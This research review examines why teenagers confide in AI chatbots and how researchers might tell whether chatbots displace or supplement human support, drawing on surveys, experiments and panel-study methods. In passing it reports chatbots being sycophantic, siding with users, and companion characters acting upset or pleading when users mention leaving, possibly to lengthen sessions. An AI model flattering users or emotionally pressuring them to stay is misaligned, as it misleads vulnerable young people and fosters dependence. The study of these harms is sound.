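A teenager may confide in a chatbot because she has nobody suitable to talk to, because a chatbot has some advantages over a person as a listener, or because a company has designed it to seem like a friend. Anyone who wants to change this behavior needs to know which reason matters most. If a boy talks to a chatbot because his parents ignored him when he asked for help, making it less friendly would only take away some comfort. But if its friendliness draws him away from people who would have listened, he might lose little from that change.

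### Lack of human support

The most direct evidence on teenagers' circumstances comes from Surgo Health, an American health research company, and the Jed Foundation, a nonprofit that works to prevent youth suicide. Surgo surveyed 1,340 people aged 13 to 24 online and by telephone in October and November 2025, according to MindSite News' *1 in 8 Youth Turn to AI for Mental Health*. In *AI Can Be A Bridge To Care*, MacPhee and Sgaier, who head the two organisations, report that 65% of those who used generative AI for their mental health did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in.

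The number of people this describes depends on a 12% figure, which published accounts explain differently. MacPhee and Sgaier write that 12% of "the young people" used AI for their mental health, while MindSite News reports 12% of all users. In Hepburn's interview *How Are Young People Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health?*, the study's lead researcher refers to 12% of "that sample". But the Jed Foundation's press release, *Youth Mental Health in the AI Era* (2026), limits the 12% to young people who reported mental health struggles. WCBM's *Youth and AI* does the same and adds that about half of the respondents had struggled in the previous two years.

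The narrower base is almost certainly the right one, which means that about 6% of all respondents, or some 80 people, had struggled and used AI for support. The 65% has a margin of error of at least ten percentage points and represents about 50 people, or 4% of everyone surveyed. Many of those 50 may have been adults.

Caregivers' responses seem to matter a good deal. MacPhee and Sgaier report that young people were two to three times more likely to have used AI for support if their caregivers had not helped when asked, or if they did not know they could get professional help. Vilcarino (2026), in *How Teens and Young People Use AI Tools for Learning*, reports that 46% of those who used AI for support had unsupportive caregivers. According to WCBM, users were 2.3 times as likely as others to name this as a barrier, which implies that about 20% of struggling young people who did not use AI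 also faced it. If these figures are right, roughly a quarter of those whose caregivers had not helped turned to AI, compared with fewer than a tenth of the rest.

These young people had gone to a caregiver first, so the chatbot did not replace that conversation. Researchers use the term "compensation" for turning to a chatbot to make up for a lack of human support. However, the survey recorded only the young people's own accounts, and someone in great distress may remember a clumsy response as no response at all.

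Users also reported more trouble with cost and transport. About a third relied on AI instead of professional care, and this group was two and a half times as likely to have been unaware that professional help was possible. An interviewee in Harvard Gazette's *AI use surging for mental health help among young people* (2026) describes an acute shortage of child psychiatrists and says that only half of people with mental health needs get treatment. Such shortages may explain why depressed teenagers ask chatbots for help, but not why teenagers ask them about quarrels with friends.

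It isn't clear how satisfied these users were. Vilcarino reports that 69% found AI helpful, but MacPhee and Sgaier report that half felt neutral or negative about the support and a third wished they had not used it. The questions probably differed, and a person can find a conversation with AI helpful and still regret having had to rely on it. Users whose only support was AI were less positive than those who also had professional help, perhaps because their problems were worse to begin with.

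Surgo also sorted all its respondents into groups by how they used AI. One group, 9% of the sample, consisted of emotionally vulnerable young people who turned to AI for connection. Respondents who had been bullied were 3.6 times as likely to belong to it. Some link was to be expected, since the group was described partly by its emotional vulnerability.

Chatbots also attract young people who have other sources of help, so a lack of support cannot be the whole explanation. McBain and colleagues found that young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to have asked a chatbot for advice. Across the three countries that Bickham and colleagues surveyed, more than half of the teenagers had also sought advice from parents or peers on the subjects they took to a chatbot.

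Teenagers who have a chatbot and trust it don't necessarily confide in it. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), a study of Chinese middle-school pupils, most rated chatbots fairly high for trust but used them mainly for homework and other practical tasks.

### Advantages of a machine listener

Some of a chatbot's appeal would remain if its maker removed the name, the warmth and the persona. The best descriptions of this appeal come from *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026). Hopelab, an American youth wellbeing organisation, and Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving spoke to 30 people aged 14 to 22 in spring 2026. Nineteen were high school students in focus groups, some of whom did not use chatbots for emotional support and strongly opposed doing so. The other eleven used chatbots for emotional support and were interviewed individually. The researchers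 deliberately recruited many LGBTQ+ participants and young people of colour. Interviews like these can reveal reasons that a questionnaire would miss, but they can't show how common each reason is. Many of the published quotations also come from young adults.

Participants repeatedly mentioned fear of judgement. One teenage girl asked a chatbot questions about her body because she felt no one was there to judge her. About three-quarters of the American and French teenagers surveyed by Bickham and colleagues said a chatbot they often used was nonjudgmental. In the Reddit posts collected by Namvarpour and colleagues, one writer had tried different pronouns with a chatbot because it felt less awkward than with a person. Another found it easier to describe panic through a role-play scene than to explain it directly to someone. The Dutch adolescents interviewed by Kullberg and colleagues had kept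 quiet for similar reasons, such as embarrassment or expecting a bad reaction.

Other participants did not want to burden anyone. One young adult in the Hopelab interviews had been telling a friend about troubles with a partner. When the friend went through a breakup and no longer wanted to hear about conflicts, the young adult turned to a chatbot out of respect. Another avoided unloading mental health problems on friends and thought some things were best dealt with alone. The Surgo respondents also said they did not want to burden others. This worry is considerate, but it can be mistaken, because a friend might be glad to listen if asked.

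A chatbot is also available at any hour. One young woman asked for help with stress at four in the morning, and the chatbot suggested a common calming exercise that involves paying attention to the senses. Another now goes to ChatGPT before people because she doesn't want to wait two or three days for a call or a text. Namvarpour and colleagues grouped 1,553 of the 3,930 posts they studied under chatbots as an always available source of emotional support, though their search terms favoured posts about attachment and distress. Fast replies can also change what people expect of others. One Hopelab participant became irritated when friends did not reply as fast as the chatbot.

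A chatbot gives teenagers in particular some independence. To see a therapist, they usually have to ask a parent to find one, pay and perhaps drive them there, which means telling the parent that something is wrong. Hannah Kemp, Surgo's chief solutions officer, gave this as one reason young people find ChatGPT easier. A writer in the Reddit posts also valued getting support without waiting for permission or an appointment. Adolescents normally come to regard feelings as private, so even a teenager who gets on well with her parents might prefer to get support without involving them.

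Some participants went to chatbots for advice rather than comfort. A teenage boy was nervous before an important football match, with his team's best player injured. His father told him to focus on the game, which didn't help, while the chatbot gave him several specific ways to calm down. A teenage girl felt that her parents gave her quick fixes when she wanted to discuss a problem in depth. The Dutch adolescents had mostly wanted comfort. The difference may lie in the situation, since a boy about to play a match needs something he can do right away.

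Participants also valued a chatbot as a neutral judge. When she had conflicts, one young woman asked ChatGPT whether she was in the wrong, because people close to her might take her side. But ChatGPT has only her account and may be sycophantic, so it may take her side too, which is a problem if she is trying to repair a quarrel. A teenage girl in the same study said AI panders to users, and asked why anyone would then talk to a person who might disagree.

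### Beliefs about privacy

Some of the Hopelab participants also believed that what they told a chatbot could not be used against them. One young adult thought a ChatGPT log was exclusive to the user and could be deleted. This belief combines the question of whether people the user knows will find out with the question of whether the company can read, keep or use the conversation. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026), an interview study of 15 long-term users of companion chatbots, makes a similar distinction between privacy within the conversation and privacy from the company.

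A teenager who confides in a chatbot is mostly right that people she knows won't find out what she said. The chatbot won't tell her classmates, and nobody at school will see her going to an appointment. This matters to teenagers like the Dutch adolescent who avoided her school psychologist because she feared others would find out. But a parent may read her chats on an unlocked phone, and some families install monitoring apps such as Aura's.

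She would be wrong to expect the same from the company. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots for mental health support, calls their sense of privacy illusory. HIPAA, the American law on the confidentiality of health records, does not cover these conversations, courts can order companies to hand them over, and terms of service allow companies to share the data and train models on it. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* adds that most services train on conversations unless the user opts out, and that leaks have exposed chats containing full names and addresses. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy and gains from such warnings, but its point about training agrees with *Engagement-Optimized Care*.

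Deleting chats is not a reliable remedy either. One writer in the Reddit posts meant only to hide a conversation but found most of the older chats gone. Another suspected that the company might keep data even with the history turned off. In both cases the company, not the user, controlled the record. Some of the adults in *Engagement-Optimized Care* used temporary chats or services that did not require an account. This reduces what a company can link to a person, but the company still receives the messages.

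It is less certain that teenagers confide because they are mistaken about privacy. Participants in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), who were not teenagers, on average disagreed that their chats would stay private, yet 26% had used ChatGPT for mental health support. The long-term companion users also knew of the risk and took steps to protect personal information from companies.

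Teenagers' views on privacy vary. *Understanding Adolescents' Perceptions of Benefits and Risks in Health AI Technologies* (2025) describes what adolescents thought of imagined health tools, including one that would be present during a medical check-up. Some worried about who could see their information, while a few did not expect anyone to use it against them. Participants were uncomfortable with the check-up tool when the subject was mental health, sex or drugs. But a doctor would also be in the room at a check-up, whereas a teenager typing in her bedroom may feel alone. None of these studies measured how many teenagers think their chats are private, or whether they would confide less if they knew more. A girl who mainly wants to keep something from her classmates may know that a company stores it and not mind.

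### Relational and transparent chatbots

Developers can also make a chatbot more inviting by the way it talks. A chatbot with a relational style expresses care, closeness and commitment as a friend would, while one with a transparent style makes clear that it is not human and explains its limits. One young man in the Hopelab interviews preferred ChatGPT to therapy because it replied as if it had been through the same thing. ChatGPT has had no such experience, so this part of its appeal comes from how its developer trained or instructed it to talk.

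*I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) compared the two styles in an online experiment with 284 pairs of American parents and adolescents. The adolescents were 11 to 15 years old, with an average age of 13. Half were boys, 94% had used a chatbot, and 58% had used a companion app. Every participant read two conversations, in random order, in which a student complains that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. The researchers generated both with GPT-4.5, at 175 and 179 words.

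In the relational version, the chatbot tells the student that being ignored must have hurt, that it hates what happened, and that it cares and is always there to listen. It ends by saying it is proud of the student and will support them whatever happens. In the transparent version, the chatbot explains that AI has no feelings, that many students feel left out in such situations, and that groups sometimes overlook good ideas by accident. In both versions, the student decides to bring it up with their group the next day. Neither chatbot suggests talking to a parent, teacher or friend.

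After each conversation, the adolescents rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 on five questions about how human it seemed, five about how much they liked it, and one each about trust, emotional closeness and helpfulness. The last column of the table gives the published effect size, partial eta squared. This is the share of variation in the ratings that the style explains, after removing variation due to certain other factors. By convention, 0.01 is small, 0.06 medium and 0.14 large.

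| Adolescents' rating | Relational | Transparent | Gap | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.79 | 0.250 |
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.73 | 0.018 |
| Liking | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.61 | 0.040 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.41 | 0.011 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.31 | 0.021 |

Kim and colleagues report that the relational chatbot scored significantly higher on everything except helpfulness, and conclude that a transparent style could make a chatbot seem less human without making it seem less useful. Judging by the averages, though, the adolescents probably did find the relational chatbot somewhat more helpful. The gap in helpfulness was larger than the gap in trust, and with 284 participants it would have been significant in a simple comparison of the two averages. The non-significant result probably depends on how the analysis adjusted for characteristics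 such as age and gender. This may also be why closeness and human-likeness have such different effect sizes although their gaps are nearly equal.

The researchers then asked the adolescents which chatbot they would choose to talk to in real life. Of the 253 who chose one or liked both equally, 66.8% chose the relational chatbot, 13.8% chose the transparent one and 19.4% liked both. Another 27 wanted neither. Parents, choosing for their child, picked the relational chatbot less often (53.4%) and the transparent one more often (28.8%). The overall difference between parents and adolescents was small, with a Cramér's V of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

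The wording of the answer options may have contributed to that difference. Parents chose between a friendly "best-friend" and an honest "helper", while the adolescents saw only "Chatbot A" and "Chatbot B". The word "honest" may well have swayed undecided parents. Even so, more than half of the parents picked the "best-friend" chatbot.

Adolescents who preferred the relational style had weaker relationships and more stress and anxiety. Parents rated the relationships, and the adolescents rated their own stress and anxiety, on scales where 50 is the average of a reference population and 10 points is one standard deviation. Adolescents who chose the relational chatbot averaged 46.6 for family relationships, compared with 51.9 for those who chose the transparent one. Their friendship scores were about four points below those of adolescents who liked both chatbots equally, but did not differ clearly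 from those of adolescents who chose the transparent one. They averaged 55.8 for stress and 51.3 for anxiety, compared with 51.6 and 44.9 for those who chose the transparent chatbot. Preference explained about 3% to 5% of the variation in each of these four measures. There was no clear difference in depressive symptoms, and only a weak one in social isolation.

These results are easy to overstate. Only about 35 adolescents chose the transparent chatbot, and their anxiety was well below average, while those who chose the relational one were close to average. The relational style appealed to most adolescents, including many who were doing fine, so a rule limiting it for minors would affect them too. The transparent chatbot also gave more specific advice but sounded like a leaflet, and some adolescents may have rejected its stiffness rather than its honesty. A chatbot could write warmly while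 stating plainly that it has no feelings, but the experiment did not include one.

### From a sample conversation to months of use

The adolescents in this experiment read someone else's conversation about a minor problem and didn't confide anything themselves. Their choice shows which chatbot made the better first impression, but not which one they would still be using months later, how much they would tell it, or whether they would tell their friends less.

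The effect of a chatbot's style could grow or fade over time. A promise to always be there may be touching at first but sound automatic with repetition, or it may become believable because the chatbot does answer every night. A reminder that AI has no feelings may keep some distance between user and machine, or the user may start to skip it. Real chatbots also remember earlier conversations and adapt to the user, which the transcripts could not reproduce. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which people felt a stronger bond with a relational chatbot than with a non-relational one after a week of use, but a week is short, and the study concerned physical activity rather than teenagers' troubles.

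The link with weaker relationships has a similar limit. Unhappiness at home may make a caring chatbot more attractive, but most of these adolescents had already used companion apps, which may have affected their relationships at home. To find out, researchers would need to assign teenagers to one chatbot style or the other for several months and record how much they confided in the chatbot and in people.

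For now, the posts collected by Namvarpour and colleagues are the closest thing to evidence on long-term use by teenagers. One writer described a character that acted upset when the user mentioned going away for a while. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as if it would hurt the chatbot. A third kept renewing a paid subscription because losing access felt unbearable. The posts do not show whether a company intended any of this. A character may plead with a user to stay because a developer wanted longer sessions, because another user wrote it that way, or because the model learned from fiction how lovers behave when they part.

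## What displacement and supplementation mean and how to tell them apart

Displacement means that using a chatbot causes a teenager to confide less in people or get less support from them. Knowing whether this has happened to a particular teenager would require comparing what she tells people now with what she would tell them if she had no chatbot. Nobody can observe what she would tell them, and her own past is a poor substitute because adolescents tell their parents less as they grow older anyway.

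### Ten worries a week

Suppose a teenager has ten worries a week. Without a chatbot, she tells people about six and keeps the other four to herself. She then gets a chatbot and tells it about five. The table shows some possible outcomes.

| What she tells the chatbot | Worries told to people | Told only to the chatbot | Told to no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because she has no chatbot | 6 | 0 | 4 |
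| The four untold worries, plus one she still shares with a friend | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Five of the six, all of which she still tells people | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Three untold worries, plus two of the six that she stops telling people | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Five of the six, none of which she still tells people | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| The four untold worries and one shared one, after which she takes two of the four to her mother | 8 | 2 | 0 |

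Suppose a teenager tells people about six of her worries and keeps four to herself. If she then tells a chatbot those four and one that she still shares with a friend, nothing is displaced. If she instead tells the chatbot five of the six and stops telling people about them, the number of worries she shares with people falls from six to one. In a survey, she would report telling a chatbot five worries in either case. Asking how many she had told only to the chatbot would hardly help, since she would answer four in the first case and five in the second.

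Counting worries treats them all as equal, but a girl who stops telling people that a classmate is threatening her has lost more than one who stops mentioning five tests. Averages can also hide opposite changes. If a chatbot leads one teenager to tell people four worries instead of six, and another to tell them eight instead of six, the average doesn't change.

### Time, disclosures, support and practice

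A chatbot can displace some parts of a teenager's relationships without displacing others. If she spends an evening with an AI companion instead of at a friend's house, she loses time with the friend but may still tell the friend everything at school the next day. She can also spend as much time with her family as ever but stop telling them how she feels. The median user in Maheux and colleagues' device logs spent a few seconds a day on AI apps, which is too little to take much time away from friends, but a single short message could still replace telling someone how she feels.

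Support can fall even when disclosure doesn't. If a chatbot has already calmed a girl down after a quarrel, she may tell her friend about it as a settled matter, and the friend may see no need to comfort her. Support can also continue without disclosure, as when a father notices that his daughter is upset and comforts her although she tells him nothing.

Asking for help also takes practice. A teenager has to choose someone, find a good moment, begin, and cope if the other person responds badly. Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes an article in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* that raises the concern that chatbots could disturb how young people learn to handle relationships. *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness* gives as a reason that adolescents learn to see another person's side and settle conflicts by going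 through disagreement and disappointment, whereas current companions mostly agree with them. This is an argument about development, not a measured effect. But a teenager could plausibly get less practice while staying in contact with other people, as with the Brazilian girl who had ChatGPT write her messages.

### Supplementation, compensation and preparation

Supplementation is chatbot support that adds to human support without reducing it. Compensation means making up for a lack of human support, and the idea is older than chatbots. *The adaptive ecological trap*, a study of adolescents' dependence on AI, traces it to a model that attributes excessive internet use to people's attempts to meet needs unmet elsewhere in their lives, rather than to addictive technology.

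The same teenager can show both compensation and displacement, because compensation is a reason for using a chatbot and displacement is an effect of using one. A boy whose only friend doesn't listen well may turn to a chatbot because he has nobody better to talk to, and some months later he may no longer tell the friend anything.

A teenager can also use a chatbot to prepare for a talk with a person, such as by working out what is bothering her and how to tell her mother. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, suggests that students with more support from people are better able to do this because they have someone to go to afterwards. Preparing can lead a teenager to confide in people more than she would have without the chatbot, as in the last row of the table. But the talk may never happen, for example if she drafts an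 apology, feels better and doesn't send it. Researchers would therefore need to count the talks that took place, not only those teenagers planned.

### Earlier research on the internet

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on earlier technologies. *Internet Paradox* (1998), by Robert Kraut and colleagues, followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households through their first one to two years online. Heavier users talked less with their families, saw their social circles shrink and became lonelier. *Internet Paradox Revisited*, a three-year follow-up, found that these harmful effects had faded. In a second group, people who had just bought a computer or television, most did better the more they used the internet, but introverts and people with little support did worse. If the internet compensated for a lack of company, one would expect them to have done better.

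Valkenburg and Peter (2007), in *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being*, compared the displacement hypothesis with what they called the stimulation hypothesis. Both hold that online communication changes how much time teenagers spend with friends, which affects the quality of the friendships and then well-being, but displacement predicts less time with friends and stimulation predicts more. In a survey of 1,210 Dutch children and teenagers aged 10 to 17, those who used instant messaging more also spent more time with friends. This fits the stimulation hypothesis, though a single survey could not show which led to which. Nearly all of them (91%) used messaging often or always to talk to existing friends. Valkenburg and Peter argued that a technology is unlikely to damage friendships if people use it to maintain them, but this argument doesn't apply to chatbots, because talking to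 a chatbot isn't contact with a friend.

Displacement isn't established either when one activity rises while another falls. *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being* (Hall and Liu, 2022) found very little direct evidence that social media takes time from face-to-face contact, and concluded that it mostly takes time from other media. Face-to-face time in the United States, Britain and Australia had been falling since well before social media spread, according to the University of Kansas's *In-person socialization down, but social media isn’t to blame, researcher says* (2022). Chatbots may also take time mainly from television or games, but we can't assume that they do.

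Nowland, Necka and Cacioppo (2018), in *Loneliness and Social Internet Use*, held that both hypotheses can be true. In their account, the internet reduces loneliness when people use it to connect with others and increases loneliness when they use it to escape from others. They add that lonely people are more inclined to use it as an escape, so loneliness can be a cause of internet use as well as a result.

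### What a single survey can show

That last possibility is selection, which can produce a correlation between chatbot use and loneliness even if chatbots do no harm. Suppose a shy boy has shared two worries a week with people for years and uses a companion every night, while his classmate shares six and doesn't use one. In a survey, the difference would look like displacement, though the companion may have caused none of it. Hamaker, Mulder and van IJzendoorn (2020), in *Description, prediction and causation*, therefore consider single surveys poorly suited to finding causes, though they work well for describing who uses what.

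One way around this problem is to ask users to make the comparison themselves. In *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, Xiao (2026) asked 843 users aged 18 to 29 whether they now spent time chatting with AI that they used to spend with friends or family. Robb and Mann similarly asked about taking serious matters to a companion instead of a person. These answers are useful, but they depend on people knowing what they would otherwise have done, and Xiao warns against treating them as an objective measure. The answers in Xiao's study correlated only weakly (−0.19) with how often respondents saw friends and family, but that may partly be because a sociable person could have cut back a lot and still see people often.

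### What a repeated survey can show

Researchers who question the same teenagers several times can at least see what came first. Many use a cross-lagged panel model, which Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, sets out in full. In its simplest form, with loneliness L and chatbot use U measured at times 1 and 2, it consists of two equations:

L₂ = a + b·L₁ + c·U₁ + e

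U₂ = k + m·U₁ + n·L₁ + f

Here a and k are constants, and e and f stand for everything the equations leave out. The coefficients b and m measure how much loneliness and use persist from one time to the next. The coefficients of interest are c and n. If c is positive, among teenagers who were equally lonely at time 1, the heavier users were lonelier at time 2. If n is positive, among teenagers who used chatbots equally at time 1, the lonelier ones used them more at time 2, as one would expect from selection.

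However, c can be positive even if chatbots have no effect. Suppose that shy teenagers tend to be lonelier than others and use chatbots more, and that everyone has better and worse months. In March, Mia and Nora both score 5 out of 10 for loneliness. Mia is shy and usually scores 7, so this is a good month for her, while Nora usually scores 3, so it is a bad one for her. By June, both have moved back towards their usual scores, and Mia is lonelier than Nora. Mia also used the chatbot more in March. Because the equation adjusts only for their March scores, which were equal, her heavier use appears to have made her lonelier.

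Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, showed that lasting differences of this kind can lead researchers to find effects that don't exist or to get an effect's direction wrong. They proposed adding a random intercept, a term for each person's usual level. The model then divides a score into three parts: the group's average, the person's lasting difference from that average, and the person's difference from their own usual level at the time. The two equations apply only to this last part. Researchers can then test whether a girl who uses a chatbot more than she usually does is later lonelier than she usually is. They need at least three rounds of questions, because two aren't enough to separate a usual level from a temporary one.

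Comparing different people can give the opposite result from comparing the same person at different times. Usami gives the example of exercise: people who exercise regularly have fewer heart attacks, but a bout of intense exercise can bring one on. In the Dutch study of co-rumination, the result didn't reverse, but the link with depressive symptoms appeared only when adolescents were compared with each other, not when each was compared with themselves at different times.

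Researchers still disagree about which model to use. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* reports simulations in which the older model very often found effects that were not there. Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, recounts the reply from the older model's defenders that many psychological theories concern longer-lasting differences. They have a point about displacement. If a chatbot permanently reduced how much a girl confided in family and friends before the first questionnaire, the newer model would treat the lower level as her usual one. The newer model also doesn't remove the influence of causes that come and go, such as a breakup, which can send a teenager to a chatbot in April and leave her lonely in May.

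The choice of measure matters as much as the model. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) reached different conclusions about direction using two measures of loneliness in the same adults. Loneliness is also not the same as confiding less. Hu questioned students three times but acknowledges not measuring whether they saw less of other people. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked adult users of Character.AI how much time they spent with people, but only in the second of two surveys, so they could not tell whether that time had fallen. A direct test would replace L in the equations with the number of worries a teenager shares with people.

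### What a randomised trial can show

Researchers can't observe displacement in a single teenager, but a randomised trial could estimate it on average. They would randomly choose which teenagers get a chatbot, then compare how much each group confides in people. Random assignment would make the groups similar on average in shyness, family life and everything else, so a later difference would estimate the chatbot's effect. This average could still hide opposite effects on different teenagers.

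Trials have practical weaknesses too. Participants drop out or ignore their instructions, and a teenager assigned to go without one chatbot can easily open another. If researchers let participants choose how much to use the chatbot, comparing heavy and light users within the trial reintroduces selection bias. A trial of a few weeks might detect that teenagers confide less in family and friends, but it would probably miss a loss of practice that builds up over several years.

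### Hostile parents and relieved friends

Some displaced disclosures are no loss to the teenager. For example, a boy whose father mocks him when he admits to being afraid might tell his father about two worries a week, mostly because his father presses him, and none once he has a chatbot. His father then knows less about him, but the boy has lost no support, since mockery wasn't support, and he may well be better off. It is clearer to count disclosures and support separately than to exclude such cases from displacement, which would require researchers to judge every parent's response before counting anything. Excluding them would also overlook that the father may no longer know if somebody is threatening his son.

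The chatbot may still displace support that the boy has not yet received. Without the chatbot, he might have gone to an aunt or a teacher after a few bad months. If it comforts him just enough that he doesn't, it has displaced that help, even though a comparison with his life before the chatbot would show no drop in support.

Suppose a girl messages two friends every night about the same quarrel. They are fond of her but tired of the subject, and are relieved when she starts sending half of those messages to ChatGPT instead. This is still displacement, because the chatbot leads her to confide in them less. Her support may not fall, though, if they listen more willingly to the rest. In the Hopelab interviews, by contrast, one young adult's friend no longer wanted to hear about conflicts, so the chatbot was compensation.

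The friends may be relieved and still have lost something. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns from people to an AI companion, those people also lose chances to give and receive support. A friend who hears less about the girl's troubles may feel less free to bring up her own, and a researcher who questioned only the girl would miss this.

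## Whether chatbot use reduces human support

No published study yet appears to have followed teenagers from before they started using chatbots to see whether they then confided less in people. The large studies of minors surveyed them only once, and most measured distress or loneliness rather than human support. Repeated surveys and randomised trials provide better evidence about causes, but nearly all their participants are adults.

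### Distress among pupils who confide in chatbots

The largest survey comes from Ontario, where 39,761 pupils in grades 4 to 12, roughly ages 9 to 18, filled in anonymous questionnaires at school between May 2025 and March 2026. According to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*, about 21% had asked a chatbot for help with their feelings or for advice about relationships. By the study's criteria, 57.7% of these pupils had serious emotional problems, while among the others the share was 29.2%. These rates imply that about 35% of all the pupils met the criteria, so the criteria must be fairly broad. About two-thirds of the pupils who met them, by the same calculation, had not asked a chatbot for this kind of help.

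Serious problems were thus nearly twice as common among the pupils who used AI for support. The researchers, led by Kamilla Bonnesen, then adjusted for demographics, loneliness, use of AI for schoolwork and the pupils' sense of mattering to other people. After these adjustments, serious problems were only 26% more common among those who used AI for support.

The true effect of chatbots could be larger than 26%, or zero. If confiding in a chatbot makes a girl lonelier, and loneliness makes her distressed, then comparing her only with equally lonely pupils leaves out some of the harm. But a divorce at home could both distress a pupil and lead him to confide in a chatbot, and the researchers did not adjust for that.

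The survey's closest measure to human support is mattering, or feeling valued by others. Pupils who used AI for support felt less valued, but they may have felt that way before they started using chatbots. Bonnesen interprets this kind of use as a possible sign that a young person needs more human connection.

The Jed Foundation (2026) surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school pupils between October 2025 and April 2026 and found a similar pattern. Nearly three in five had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely, nearly a third had used it for advice on relationships or problems, and more than one in ten talked to it for companionship. Pupils who used AI in these ways were lonelier, had poorer mental health and were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviours. All the pupils surveyed attended schools enrolled in the foundation's programmes, so they may differ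 from American pupils in general.

The foundation described advice and companionship as uses that replace human interaction or support, but the figures it gave are only the shares of pupils who used AI in these ways. A pupil who asks ChatGPT about a quarrel and then asks her sister would still be counted. The foundation's full release in October, *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026), put the link with suicidal thoughts in its title. But Kayla Anderson, who led the research, says in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data cannot show whether AI use leads to suicidal thoughts or the reverse.

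### Young people who turn to AI more often than to people

The Rithm Project, an American organisation concerned with young people's relationships, asked about human support more directly. It surveyed 2,383 people aged 13 to 24 about how they used AI, whom they could turn to and whether they felt like a burden, as Freeland Fisher describes in *What we miss when we’re missing relationship data*. The researchers sorted respondents into four groups, and Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* gives the size of each.

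| Main use of AI | Share of respondents | Social circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | 28% | The most isolated group, and the poorest |
| Information and tasks | 39% | The strongest social lives overall, though about half felt much less connected than the rest |
| Personal and emotional support | 18% | Mixed: some had plenty of people to turn to and others very few |
| Talking to AI characters | 15% | The most high-risk use of AI |

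The researchers divided the third group again. "Social processors" use AI for support but rarely or never turn to it more than to people when they are upset. "Private processors" are likely to choose AI over people. Most social processors said they always had someone to turn to, compared with 7% of private processors. Private processors were also more than twice as likely as social processors to feel an urge to use AI more and more.

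Nearly half of the teenagers who use AI for emotional support turn to it more often than to people, according to MindSite News' *More Teens Are Turning to AI for Emotional Support* (2026). If the proportion is the same among the young adults surveyed, about 200 respondents (8% or 9% of the total) do so.

This is one of the few findings about minors that compares AI with people as sources of support. The 7% figure suggests that compensation explains a good deal of it. A boy who often finds nobody to talk to may soon turn to AI more often than to people without telling people any less than before. Displacement could also produce the 7% figure, if private processors once had people to turn to and lost touch with them after they began to rely on AI. Some teenagers who do have support might also not tick "always", for example if their mother is kind but busy. To separate compensation from displacement,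 the researchers would need to know whom the private processors talked to before they used AI.

Simple comparisons between AI users and non-users can mislead. Loneliness rose with AI use in Common Sense Media's census, but in the Rithm survey the people who used AI least were the most isolated. Money may be part of the reason, since the non-users also had the lowest socioeconomic status, and poverty can limit both a young person's access to AI and their social life. Of the non-users, 55% had chosen to avoid AI because they distrusted it or thought it harmful. The rest, who were more isolated, didn't know how to use it or what it was good for.

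LGBTQ+ respondents were among those more likely to avoid AI by choice. The Rithm Project's *It’s there when people aren’t* reports that they had the lowest rates of nearly every risky behaviour it measured, including using AI in place of people, but were more likely than others to hide their AI use. Over half of the young people in the survey did not talk about AI with parents, caregivers or teachers, so an adult would often have no way of knowing whether a child was a social or a private processor.

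### Disclosure, well-being and contact with people

If confiding in a chatbot works like confiding in a friend, people who disclose more to a chatbot might be expected to feel better. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories. The researchers measured well-being with six questions about life satisfaction, positive and negative feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

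About 12% of users said companionship was their main reason for using the chatbots, and they had lower well-being than other users (a coefficient of −0.48). Companionship users who disclosed more had lower well-being, by about 0.30 for each step up in disclosure, while other users who disclosed more had very slightly higher well-being, by 0.08 per step.

That result comes from about 130 companionship users, and it depends on how the researchers identified them. When they instead used people's descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot, such as "friend" or "partner", about half of the sample counted as companionship users. These users still had lower well-being, but the additional link with disclosure was about a third as large and no longer statistically significant.

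Unhappy people also have more to disclose. Of the conversations with high disclosure, 60.8% dealt with emotional distress and 18.0% with suicidal thoughts. People who write about these things probably felt bad before the conversation began, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that low well-being may lead people to seek companionship and disclose more, rather than the reverse. They also found that more intensive chatbot use, for any purpose, was associated with higher well-being (0.27), which would be unexpected if chatbots were harmful in general.

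The researchers measured human support by asking users about the size of their close social network. Users with smaller networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and disclosed more to them, though both links were weak (−0.03 and −0.10). This is consistent with people using chatbots to compensate for a lack of close ties. But companionship users with few close ties had well-being as low as their small networks and companionship use would predict, so there was no sign that the chatbot made up for that lack.

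Xiao's survey asked Chinese users aged 18 to 29 how much they agreed that AI had taken the place of time with people. The average score was 3.1 out of 5, close to the midpoint. Those who used AI more for companionship tended to agree more strongly (a correlation of 0.44), and those who agreed more strongly tended to be lonelier (0.36).

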